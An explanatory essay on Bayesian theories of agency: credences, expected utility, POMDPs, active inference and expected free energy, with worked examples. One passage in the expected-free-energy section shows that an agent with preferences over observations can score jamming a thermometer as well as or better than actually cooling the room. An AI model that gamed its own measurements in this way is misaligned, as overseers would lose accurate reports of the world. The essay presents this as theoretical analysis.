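# Bayesian theories of agency: how models of belief explain action, control and manipulation

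## What is a Bayesian theory of agency?

An agent is a being with the capacity to act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Bayesian theories of agency explain what an agent does using the probabilities it assigns to states of the world and to the results of its actions, together with some account of what it wants. They are named after Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 paper contains some of the core ideas about how evidence should change a probability. Economists, neuroscientists, roboticists and philosophers of mind use these theories, some to build agents and others to describe existing ones.

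### Belief and desire

If a woman crosses a dark room and presses a light switch, we would ordinarily explain her action by a desire (she wanted light) and a belief (pressing the switch would provide it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* traces the modern form of this explanation to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held in the 1950s and 1960s that to act intentionally is to act for a reason, typically a goal together with a view of how to attain it. Davidson added that the belief and desire cause the action, and this causal version became the standard theory. The belief and desire must cause the action in the right way, however. If the woman's desire for light makes her so jittery that she stumbles against the switch, her belief and desire have caused the light to go on, but she has not turned it on intentionally. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal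 chains, and they have been the most serious problem for the standard theory.

One event can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. If a burglar is outside, the woman who turns on the light also alerts him. She does both with one movement of a finger, but only turning on the light is intentional, because only that was part of what she wanted and believed.

This kind of explanation leaves out how strong the beliefs and desires are. A woman who wants to turn on the light will walk over to the switch if she is fairly sure where it is, but may prefer the torch on her phone if she has hardly any idea. To work out when the torch becomes the better choice, we need numbers for how strongly she believes and how much she wants.

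### From evidence to belief

Bayesians call the strength of a belief a credence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for it. Credences in a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, must be non-negative and sum to 1. When evidence arrives, the agent drops to zero every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Bayes' rule puts the second norm in a more convenient form. Write s for a hidden state, which is a feature of the world that the agent cannot observe directly and must infer, and o for an observation:

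p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / p(o)

Here p(s) is the prior, the probability of the state before the observation. The likelihood, p(o | s), is the probability of the observation if the state is s. The posterior, p(s | o), is the probability of the state after the observation. The denominator, p(o), is the total probability of the observation across all states, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to 1.

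Suppose the woman thinks the switch is equally likely to be by the door or by the window, with probability 0.5 each. She then sees a faint glint by the door. The probability of such a glint is 0.8 if the switch is by the door and 0.2 if it is by the window, since a hinge or a picture frame could also produce it. The total probability of the glint is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the posterior probability that the switch is by the door is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 0.8. If she had initially given the door a probability of 0.1, the same glint would have raised it to only about 0.31.

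The two norms do not determine which of those priors she should have had. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also want priors to be free from bias, which they think requires, roughly, spreading credences evenly unless there is a reason not to. The disagreement matters for agency because an observer who may choose the prior freely can make many actions look reasonable.

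The best-known argument for having probabilistic credences appeals to action. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and her credences fix the prices she will pay for bets. She pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. She has then spent $105 to collect exactly $100. Bayesians call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they conclude that she should not have had those credences. The obvious objection is that a person who loathes the anxiety of gambling may be very confident of something and still reasonably refuse to bet on it. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour, because what people do also depends on what they want, and the effects of beliefs and wants cannot be cleanly separated.

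### Generative models, and the distance between beliefs

The prior and the likelihood together make up a generative model, the joint probability that an agent assigns to hidden states and observations:

p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s)

In the example, the model has four probabilities: 0.4 for a switch by the door with a glint, 0.1 for a switch by the door without one, 0.1 for a switch by the window with a glint, and 0.4 for a switch by the window without one. The model is generative because one could use it to produce imaginary data, by drawing a state and then an observation given that state. With Bayes' rule, one can use the same model to infer the state from an observation. If the agent can move things, the model must also include how its actions change the hidden states.

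Many of the theories need a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the woman's posterior (0.8, 0.2) against her prior (0.5, 0.5), with logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.28 bits, which is one measure of how much she learned from the glint. The order of the distributions matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Swapping them here gives about 0.32 bits.

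### From belief to choice

The standard rule for turning beliefs into choices is to take the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent prefers an outcome, and the expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(A) = Σ p(outcome | A) × U(outcome)

Suppose getting the room light on is worth 10 to the woman, a wasted walk is worth 0, and staying put with the phone's torch is worth 7. Before the glint, walking to the door has an expected utility of 5, so she should use the torch. After the glint, walking has an expected utility of 8, so she should walk, even though her preferences haven't changed.

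The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without the umbrella 10, then taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking it now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4. Decision theorists therefore usually treat utility like temperature, where one can shift the zero or change the unit but not stretch one part of the scale.

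Decision theorists disagree about what "given the act" means. Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability, so an agent's own choice counts as evidence about the world. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would bring about. The two readings agree in everyday cases but differ in the Newcomb problem, where an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing $1,000. A predictor with a 90% success rate has put $1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the second box. Evidential decision theorists say the agent should leave the $1,000, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theorists say the agent should take it, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Any theory that treats action as a kind of inference has to specify how an agent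 should learn from what it has just done.

Expected utility theory describes how people ought to choose, and it often fails to predict how they do choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists four challenges to it as a norm: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. It is still the baseline that the other theories modify.

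### Acting over time

Most behaviour is a series of choices, each of which changes what the agent will see next. The standard mathematical model of such behaviour is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates it with a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot sometimes turns too far, and a corridor sometimes looks to it like a corner.

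A POMDP has a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of observations. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. An observation function O gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. A reward function gives the agent's immediate payoff. The agent's task is to maximise the reward it can expect over time, with later rewards usually discounted. Since it cannot see the state, it carries a belief state b, a probability for every possible state, and after each action a and observation o it revises b by Bayes' rule:

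b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / p(o | a, b)

The sum over s predicts where the action will have led, and the factor O corrects the prediction by what the agent then observes.

Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. An agent starts with a probability of one third for each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west; if a wall blocks it, it stays where it is. If it does not then see the goal, its probabilities become 0.1 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After a second attempt to move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the agent has learnt a good deal about where it is from not seeing the goal.

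Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which keeps its beliefs up to date, and a policy, which is a rule that maps beliefs to actions. They preferred policies to plans, which are fixed sequences of actions, because fixed sequences rarely run as expected in an unreliable world. (Papers on active inference often use "policy" to mean what is here called a plan.) They also did not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask for directions takes time, and walking into a wall gives the agent information. Because the method is so general, exact solutions are often infeasible to compute. It also assumes that the agent starts with a complete and correct model of how the world works.

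The starting beliefs, the transition function and the observation function make up the agent's generative model. The reward function is separate, though Bayesian theories of agency differ on whether it has to be.

### Producing action and interpreting it

A theory built from these parts can specify a mechanism that produces action, as when an engineer programs a robot to store a belief state, update it and choose actions using a policy. It can instead state when an observer is justified in describing a system as having beliefs and goals, regardless of how the system works inside.

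If someone recorded what the office robot does after every possible history of observations and copied the results into a second robot as a lookup table, the two robots would behave identically. The POMDP would fit both equally well as an interpretation of their behaviour, but it would correctly describe the mechanism of only the first, because the second never computes a probability.

Philosophers have long disagreed about which of these matters for having a mind. Daniel Dennett held that treating a system as having beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance, is appropriate if it yields good predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the standard theory of action are realists, who require the system to have the right internal states with the right contents. Dennett's view risks attributing mental states too widely, since people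 readily see desires even in moving shapes on a screen. Realists have to explain what makes an internal state represent anything, which is among the most disputed questions in the philosophy of mind.

Recent mathematical work on the intentional stance requires more than predictive success. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) require that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system update according to Bayes' theorem, and that the system's actions be optimal given those beliefs. They map the system's internal state to beliefs, whereas *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) starts only from externally observable behaviour.

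Describing an agent's behaviour and producing it are easy to confuse, because the same equations can serve for both. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) first describes an agent and its environment as one random process. It interprets certain probabilities in that process as the agent's predictions and preferences, and explicitly sets aside the agent's own representations. It then gives a recipe for producing behaviour, in which a program predicts what would follow from each possible sequence of actions, scores the sequences and carries out the most probable choice. The paper also claims that any reinforcement learning agent (one that learns from a reward signal) that meets the paper's assumptions behaves just like some active inference agent. If this is right, such an agent can be described in terms of active inference, but that is no evidence that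 it uses the recipe internally.

### Where the theories come from

Bayesian decision theory is the oldest of the main approaches. Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later Leonard Savage interpreted probability as a person's degree of belief and combined it with utility in a single account of rational preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* describes the field as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as of choice, so it has always been partly interpretive.

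The idea of a Bayesian brain began with perception. In the 1860s the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz studied how the senses extract information from ambiguous data, and later researchers modelled that process as probabilistic estimation. In the 1990s Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan and others proposed specific ways in which neural circuits might carry out this estimation. These proposals are claims about mechanism, so experiments on people and animals can test them.

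Planning as inference extends the same tools from perception to choice. In its best-known form, control as inference, the modeller assumes that behaviour is optimal and computes which actions are probable given that assumption. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from the 2000s on, goes further and treats both perception and action as ways of minimising one quantity, variational free energy, which is an upper bound on how improbable the agent's observations are under its model. The agent's preferences are represented as a probability distribution over outcomes, and Da Costa and colleagues use KL divergence to measure how far the outcomes expected from a course of action differ from that distribution. The intentional stance, which Dennett set out from 1971, came from the philosophy of mind and has only recently been formulated mathematically.

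### Control and manipulation

Ordinary talk of belief and desire can explain why someone turned on a light, but it is less adequate for explaining who controlled what. In the earlier example, the woman sees a glint by the door, walks over, finds the switch and alerts the burglar. Suppose the glint came from a piece of foil that an accomplice, who wanted the burglar warned, had stuck there to draw her to the door. She updated her beliefs correctly and chose the best act given her beliefs and desires. Yet the outcome was the one the accomplice wanted, and she had no idea of it.

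A friend could instead tell her, truthfully, that the switch is probably by the door. Her posterior may rise to the same 0.8, and she may take the same steps across the room, so her update alone doesn't distinguish the foil from the honest tip. If only one of them is manipulation, the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in what the accomplice believed and wanted, or in how her model of the room related to the facts. To define manipulation this way, we first need to say what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals, and for an outcome to depend on them.

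Common sense can usually fill the gap when we explain what people do, but it is a poor guide to an ant colony, a company or a computer program. Some AI safety researchers have taken an interest in the formal question. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), to which Simon McGregor and Nathaniel Virgo contributed, had support from PIBBSS, an organisation concerned with intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. McGregor also held a grant from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague.

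## How does active inference join perception and action?

In active inference, perception and action are two ways of lowering variational free energy. The agent can revise its beliefs to fit what it observes, which is perception, or act to bring its observations in line with its beliefs.

### Variational free energy

To use Bayes' rule, an agent has to calculate p(o) by summing over every hidden state. The woman looking for the light switch had only two, but a brain has to consider many features of the world at once, and the number of combinations can grow too fast to sum over. Statisticians often avoid the sum by using variational Bayes. They start with an approximate belief q(s) and adjust it until it is as close as possible to the exact posterior, p(s | o). They can't measure the closeness directly, because that would require computing the exact posterior.

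Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, set out the solution step by step. Variational free energy, F, compares the approximate belief with the generative model instead of the posterior:

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(o, s)]

The agent has everything on the right-hand side. By the definition of conditional probability, p(o, s) equals p(s | o) p(o). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

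F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o)

The first sum is the KL divergence from the approximate belief to the exact posterior. In the second, ln p(o) is the same for every state and q sums to 1, so the sum is simply ln p(o). Therefore

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

The surprisal of the observation is −ln p(o). KL divergence is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. Since the surprisal doesn't depend on q, the belief with the lowest F is also the closest to the posterior.

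In the light switch example, p(o, s) for the glint was 0.4 with the switch by the door and 0.1 with it by the window. Suppose the woman has seen the glint but still believes 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, which give units called nats,

F = 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.4) + 0.5 ln (0.5 / 0.1) = 0.916

The glint had a total probability of 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.693. The remaining 0.223 of F is the gap between her belief and the exact posterior. If she moves her belief to 0.8 and 0.2, the gap closes and F falls to 0.693, but if she overshoots to 0.95 and 0.05, F rises again to 0.787.

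Surprisal is different from the feeling of surprise. It measures how improbable an observation is under a model of the places where an organism normally lives. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a fish, which typically finds itself in water and would not survive long outside it. Friston's broader free energy principle starts from such cases and argues that living things must keep their surprisal low to stay alive. (Critics have asked why they don't all then retire to a dark, quiet room.)

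Buckley and colleagues also point out that F is not a directly measurable physical quantity and that it differs from thermodynamic free energy. To calculate it for a brain, a scientist must first decide which brain variables represent which probabilities. The claim that a brain minimises free energy therefore depends on an interpretation of the brain as well as on measurements of it.

### Changing the belief or changing the room

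Changing a belief can close the gap, but only changing the observation can reduce the surprisal. Changing the observation wouldn't help the woman, because her model gives a glint and no glint the same probability, but it does help in a case involving temperature.

Suppose an agent's prior for the temperature of a room has a mean of 20 degrees and a variance of 4. A thermometer reads 26, and its readings scatter around the true temperature with a variance of 2. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the prior has a precision of 0.25 and the reading a precision of 0.5. If both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the mean of the posterior is the average of the two numbers weighted by their precisions:

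(0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 26) / (0.25 + 0.5) = 24

The agent can reach the same answer by minimising free energy. If m is its best guess and o is the reading, then F, apart from terms that don't depend on either, is

(o − m)² / (2 × 2) + (m − 20)² / (2 × 4)

Each term is a squared prediction error, weighted by its precision. The terms add up to 9 for a guess of 20, 4.5 for a guess of 26, and 3 for a guess of 24, which is the lowest possible total while the thermometer reads 26.

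If the agent can also open a window, its forecast of 20 becomes a target. If it holds firmly to 20, its guess will hardly move, so it must cool the room to reduce the error further. Once the thermometer reads 20, both terms are zero. An agent with the original, weaker prior would also reach 20 if it kept acting. It would first cool the room towards its guess of 24, but a reading of 24 would lower the guess to about 22.7, so it would cool the room further, and so on down to 20.

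The precisions determine how much of the six-degree discrepancy the agent resolves by changing its belief and how much it leaves for action. If the prior has a variance of 0.1 instead of 4, the posterior mean is 20.3, and the agent has to remove nearly all of the discrepancy by opening the window. If the thermometer has a variance of 0.1 and the prior variance stays at 4, the posterior mean is about 25.9, and the agent mostly learns that the room is hot.

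Buckley and colleagues simulated a similar agent on a line with a heat source at one point. The agent could sense the local temperature and how quickly it was changing, and could set its own velocity. It started at a temperature of 20, and its generative model gave it a desired temperature of 4. At first the researchers kept it still. When its senses were far more precise than its model, it estimated the temperature correctly. When the two were equally precise, its estimate settled between the real and desired temperatures, so its preference distorted its perception. Once the researchers let the agent with equally precise senses and model move, it travelled away from the heat until its sensed, estimated and desired temperatures agreed.

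In the agent's false model of the world, the temperature drifted towards 4 by itself. In the simulated world, nothing changed unless the agent moved, so the agent made the prediction come true by moving. The agent also needed to know how its movements would affect its readings, and Buckley and colleagues built that knowledge in.

### Predictive coding

The temperature example suggests a way for neurons to do this. To reduce F, the agent can change its guess at a rate proportional to

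0.5 × (26 − m) − 0.25 × (m − 20)

When the guess is 20, this equals 3, so the guess rises. At 24, the reading pulls the guess up and the prior pulls it down, each with a strength of 1, so the guess stops changing. A circuit could do this using only two errors and a weight for each.

Predictive coding is the hypothesis that the brain works in roughly this way, with many levels arranged in a hierarchy. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) illustrates it with reading. The meaning of a phrase predicts words, the words predict letters, and the letters predict lines and edges. Each level sends predictions to the level below, which sends back only the difference between the prediction and its own activity. The higher level uses this error to revise its estimate, and the exchange continues until the errors are as small as possible. The higher levels also supply priors, which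 the brain needs because sensations are ambiguous. For example, a small image on the retina could come from a small object nearby or a large one far away.

One can accept that brains minimise free energy without accepting predictive coding, which is a more specific claim about what neurons do. The usual version also makes a strong simplifying assumption. Buckley and colleagues derive the sum of squared errors by assuming that the agent's belief is a narrow Gaussian, so the brain represents the most likely cause of a sensation and not the full spread of possibilities. This is reasonable for a room's temperature, but it would poorly describe the woman's belief before she saw the glint, when the switch was equally likely to be in either of two places and certainly not halfway between them.

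### Movement as a fulfilled prediction

In the standard account of movement, the brain works out what commands to send to the muscles. An inverse model converts a desired result into a command, and a forward model uses a copy of the command to predict what the movement will feel like. In optimal control theory, the brain picks the command that minimises a cost function. Adams and colleagues propose that the motor cortex sends predictions instead of commands. These are predictions of proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how stretched the muscles are, and the spinal cord produces the movements that fulfil them.

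Active inference explains movement by the same mechanism that makes a knee jerk. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the muscle suddenly stretches. Receptors in the muscle signal the stretch to the spinal cord, where motor neurons make the muscle contract until the receptors return to their earlier state. In the theory's terms, the tap creates a mismatch in the spinal cord between expected and sensed muscle length, and the reflex removes it. The brain can create the same mismatch without a tap by changing the expected length. The muscle then contracts until the limb is where the brain predicted.

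Reflexes can resolve proprioceptive errors, but they can't make a scene match a mistaken visual prediction, so the brain has to revise the prediction. *Active inference and speech motor control* makes a similar distinction for speech, in which a speaker resolves proprioceptive errors by moving and auditory errors by updating beliefs.

Adams and colleagues argue that it matters whether we call the descending signal a command or a prediction, because the muscle contractions needed to put a hand in a certain place depend on where the hand starts. A signal that specified contractions would move the hand to different final positions from different starting points, while one that specified the result would bring it to the same place. They cite experiments by Michael Graziano in which half a second of electrical stimulation at a point in a monkey's motor cortex moved its arm to a particular location,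 wherever the arm began. They acknowledge that such long stimulation is unnatural and that its interpretation is disputed.

They also compared the wiring of the motor and visual systems. In the visual system, the connections they take to carry predictions downwards are widely spread and tend to modulate their targets, while those carrying errors upwards are more focused and tend to drive them. They found that the motor cortex's descending connections mostly resemble the first kind, although the cortical layers where these connections begin fit less well. This is some evidence against the idea that the motor cortex sends simple commands, but less clearly evidence for active inference. An older rival, threshold control theory, also says that the brain leaves the calculation of muscle commands to reflexes, but it doesn't treat the descending signals as predictions.

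### Why the brain must discount a limb at rest

Just before a man raises his arm, he predicts that it is in the air, while signals from his muscles correctly indicate that it is by his side. If his brain treated this mismatch as it treats prediction errors in vision, it would correct the prediction and the arm would not move.

The brain can resolve this conflict by adjusting precision. Suppose the man predicts an angle of 30 degrees and senses an angle of 0. If the sensation has three times the precision of the prediction, the combined estimate is 7.5 degrees, which loses most of the intended movement. If the sensation has a third of the prediction's precision, the estimate is 22.5 degrees. The brain must therefore turn down the precision of sensations that indicate a still limb for long enough to let the movement happen. Friston's group calls this sensory attenuation.

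Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, tested this in a simulation. They gave an agent a prior belief that it was about to generate a brief force, and varied how much its sensory precision fell as the expected force rose. The agent produced the expected force when the attenuation was set to 6. At 2, sensory errors outweighed the prediction, and the agent confidently inferred that nothing was happening. Brown and colleagues call this a failure of movement, but across a range of settings they reported about half the maximum movement at 2, so the transition seems to be gradual. The attenuation also can't be total, because in their equations the same precision-weighted error drives the reflex, and an agent that gave its sensations no weight would not move.

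An agent that discounts its senses while it moves should also feel less. Brown and colleagues use this to explain why people can hardly tickle themselves. They also suggest that athletes who "choke" under pressure may be attending too closely to their own movements, which raises the precision of the sensations they need to ignore. The simulation shows that this explanation is coherent, but not that athletes' brains work this way.

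### Replacing reward with belief

The theory began as an account of perception. In 2006 Friston and two colleagues proposed a free energy principle for the brain, building on work by Hinton and others, who had used a similar quantity to train neural networks. Friston's group then asked what would happen if an agent also chose its sensory data to lower free energy.

An early demonstration used the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car too weak to drive straight out of a valley must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, reported that an agent minimising free energy could solve it without any notion of reward, value or utility. By 2010 the group had also simulated eye movements and goal-directed movements, and had concluded that an agent could move simply by expecting the sensory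 consequences of moving.

Work on active inference addressed decision theory in 2012, under the description "optimal control without cost functions". *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) explains how this works for a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An active inference agent has prior beliefs about how states will change, instead of a reward function, and it acts to make its observations as probable as possible under those beliefs. If it expects states to change as they would under the best policy, it will follow that policy. Friston, Adams and Montague think this avoids a circularity in the usual approach, which defines optimal behaviour as whatever maximises value, and value as whatever optimal behaviour maximises.

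If any optimal policy can be written into an agent's prior, it is not surprising that the agent behaves optimally, and the hard question is where the prior came from. Friston, Adams and Montague answer that higher levels of the brain's model, and ultimately evolution, shape the priors of lower levels. They also say they aim to fit optimal control into a larger framework, not to offer a new way of carrying it out.

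### What a reflex cannot do

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that the agent already has. It can't by itself compare two plans, because neither has produced any observations yet. Suppose the only way to cool the room is to walk down a hot corridor and turn on a fan. An agent that only reduces its present error will turn back at the corridor, because every step into the heat increases that error. One could give the agent a prior belief that it will walk down the corridor, but whoever supplied that belief would have done the planning for it.

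*Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) calls behaviour reactive if it fulfils predicted sensations without anticipating the future consequences of acting, and puts reflexes and thermostats in this category. To plan, an agent needs a generative model that includes its own possible actions and the observations each would bring. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) moved towards such planning by giving the agent a prior belief that its actions will minimise the KL divergence between the states it can attain and the states it desires. Later versions of active inference score each plan by its expected free energy, which also takes into account the information the plan is expected to provide.

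## How does an active inference agent choose a plan?

An active inference agent gives every plan a score, its expected free energy, and favours the plans with the lowest scores. A plan's score falls if the agent expects it to bring preferred outcomes or to reveal something about hidden states. The agent can walk down a hot corridor to reach a fan because it scores the whole trip, not just the next step.

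### Expected free energy

To score a plan, the agent needs predictions and preferences. Its generative model supplies the predictions: q(s), the probability of each hidden state if it follows the plan, and q(o), the probability of each observation. Its prior preferences are a probability distribution C(o), which gives high probabilities to the observations it wants. (Philosophers dispute whether a want can really be a kind of belief.) The expected free energy, G, is

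G = KL(q(o) ‖ C(o)) + Σ q(s) H[p(o | s)]

The first term is the risk, which measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second is the ambiguity, where H stands for entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is high when a state could produce many different observations. An agent that reduces ambiguity goes where it can tell clearly from its observations what is happening. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to someone who has lost their keys at night and looks under the streetlight first, because they would recognise the keys if they were there.

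Other papers write the score as

G = −Σ q(o) ln C(o) − Σ q(o) KL(q(s | o) ‖ q(s))

The first part is the negative of the expected log preference. The second part subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its belief about the state.

The two formulas are equal. By the definition of KL divergence, the risk is −Σ q(o) ln C(o) − H[q(o)]. Adding the ambiguity gives

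G = −Σ q(o) ln C(o) − (H[q(o)] − Σ q(s) H[p(o | s)])

The bracket is the mutual information between the state and the observation. It measures how much knowing the state would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the observation. Mutual information is symmetric, so the bracket also measures how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the state, which is the expected information gain.

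The equality holds only if the preferences are over observations. Many papers define them over hidden states instead, which makes the risk KL(q(s) ‖ C(s)). For that case, Da Costa and colleagues give only an inequality, with risk plus ambiguity at least as large as the second formula. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) treats the two versions as distinct cost functions. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also warns against assuming they are interchangeable.

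Whether an agent's preferences are about its observations or about the state of the world can change what it does. Suppose an agent wants a thermometer to read 20 degrees, and can either cool the room or jam the thermometer at 20. If the thermometer is perfectly reliable, both plans make the preferred reading certain and leave no ambiguity, so they have the same score. If the thermometer is slightly noisy, jamming it has the better score. An agent that wants the room itself to be at 20 degrees would reject jamming, because the room would stay hot and the risk would stay high.

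### Choosing in a T-maze

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, set out the standard procedure. The agent infers the present state from its observations by minimising variational free energy. For each plan, it uses its model to predict the states and observations that would follow, and adds up the expected free energy of the steps. It then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

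p(plan) = exp(−G(plan)) / Σ exp(−G)

For each action it could take now, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with that action. It then takes the action with the largest total. After the next observation it starts again, so it does not have to follow the rest of any plan.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, apply this to a simplified T-maze. One arm contains cheese and the other a shock, and each arm is equally likely to have the cheese. The agent can go left, right or to a cue, which shows where the cheese is. It has two moves, but it can't leave an arm once it has entered, so it sees the same thing on the next step whatever it does. The best plan is therefore to visit the cue and then the cheese. Wilson and colleagues let the agent plan only one step ahead, so that it can't choose the cue by predicting that it will reach the cheese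 afterwards.

Suppose the agent's log preferences are 2 for cheese, −2 for a shock, and 0 for each of the two signals. We subtract ln(e² + e⁻² + 1 + 1) = 2.254 from each so that the corresponding probabilities sum to 1. The log preferences are then −0.254 for cheese, −4.254 for a shock and −2.254 for each signal. An arm gives cheese or a shock with probability 0.5 each, so its expected log preference is −2.254, the same as for the cue.

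In Wilson and colleagues' model, the agent gains information only from the cue, not from the arms. Before visiting the cue, it thinks the cheese is equally likely to be in either of two locations. Afterwards it knows which one is right, a gain of one bit, or 0.693 nats. Each score in the table equals the value in the second column minus the information gain, or equivalently, risk plus ambiguity.

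| Action | Minus expected log preference | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.254 | 0 | 1.561 | 0.693 | 2.254 | 0.25 |
| Right | 2.254 | 0 | 1.561 | 0.693 | 2.254 | 0.25 |
| Cue | 2.254 | 0.693 | 1.561 | 0 | 1.561 | 0.50 |

The agent takes the most probable action and visits the cue. If the signal points right, going right is certain to lead to the cheese and has a score of 0.254. Staying at the cue would only repeat the signal and has a score of 2.254, while going left has a score of 4.254. The probabilities of these actions are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the agent goes right and finds the cheese.

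Some versions of active inference draw an action at random from these probabilities instead of choosing the most probable action. With these preferences, such an agent would enter an arm blindly half the time.

The preference for the cue also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Wilson and colleagues' model has a single hidden state for being in an arm and treats what the agent finds there as random, with even odds, so the agent learns nothing about the state from what it finds. A modeller could just as reasonably include the location of the cheese in the hidden state. Finding cheese on the left would then be as informative as the signal. Each arm would score 1.561, the same as the cue, and an agent planning one step ahead would have no reason to prefer the cue, even though it would learn the cheese's location from an arm too late to use it.

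### Information as a means and as an end

An agent needs no special interest in information to visit the cue. An agent that maximises expected utility, with utilities of 2 for cheese, −2 for a shock and 0 for a signal, also visits the cue if it plans both steps. Entering an arm first gives it either cheese twice or a shock twice, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0. Visiting the cue and then entering the arm the signal indicates gives it 0 + 2 = 2. If it planned only one step ahead, it would be indifferent between all three actions.

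A visit to the cue is therefore poor evidence for active inference unless we know how far ahead the agent plans. The theories' predictions differ more clearly when the agent can't use the information. Suppose the signal shows which of two lamps is on in another room, which has nothing to do with the cheese, and seeing it is slightly unpleasant, with a log preference of −0.5. If the agent's model includes the lamps as a hidden state, the signal still provides 0.693 nats of information. An active inference agent planning one step ahead will visit the cue, because this gain outweighs the penalty of 0.5. An agent that maximises expected utility will go straight to an arm, because the signal is unpleasant and wouldn't improve its next choice.

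Wilson and colleagues propose a change that might remove this difference. The agent would count information gain only for the kinds of observation it has preferences about, so that it explores what it would like to exploit or avoid. It could then ignore the lamps, although the modeller would have to decide in advance which observations mattered.

Doubling all the utilities of an expected utility agent doesn't change its choices, but doubling the log preferences of an active inference agent can. In the lamp example, doubling them raises the penalty for the signal to 1, while its information is still worth only 0.693, so the agent now refuses it. The scale of the preferences determines how much the agent values getting what it wants relative to finding things out. A modeller who fits the theory to behaviour therefore has to estimate that scale as well as the order of the preferences.

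### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues ask when an active inference agent would act exactly like one that maximises reward. They turn a reward function R(s) into preferences with the formula

C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

β measures how strongly the agent wants reward. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the states with the highest reward, and differences in expected reward outweigh everything else in the score. Information gain and ambiguity then affect only the choice among action sequences that tie for the most expected reward. Among these, the agent prefers those that keep its options open and make its observations informative.

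Even then, the result holds only if the agent knows the reward function and the probability of every transition, plans over a finite number of steps, and infers hidden states exactly. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the standard procedure is Bellman optimal for planning one step ahead, but not beyond. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other policy yields more expected reward from any state at any time.

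Standard active inference fails over longer horizons because it doesn't plan backwards. Backward induction, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used for chess in 1913, finds the best action for every situation at the last step, then uses those answers to find the best action at the step before, and so on back to the present. Standard active inference instead gives weight to every fixed sequence of actions, including sequences the agent would abandon once it saw the results of its earlier actions.

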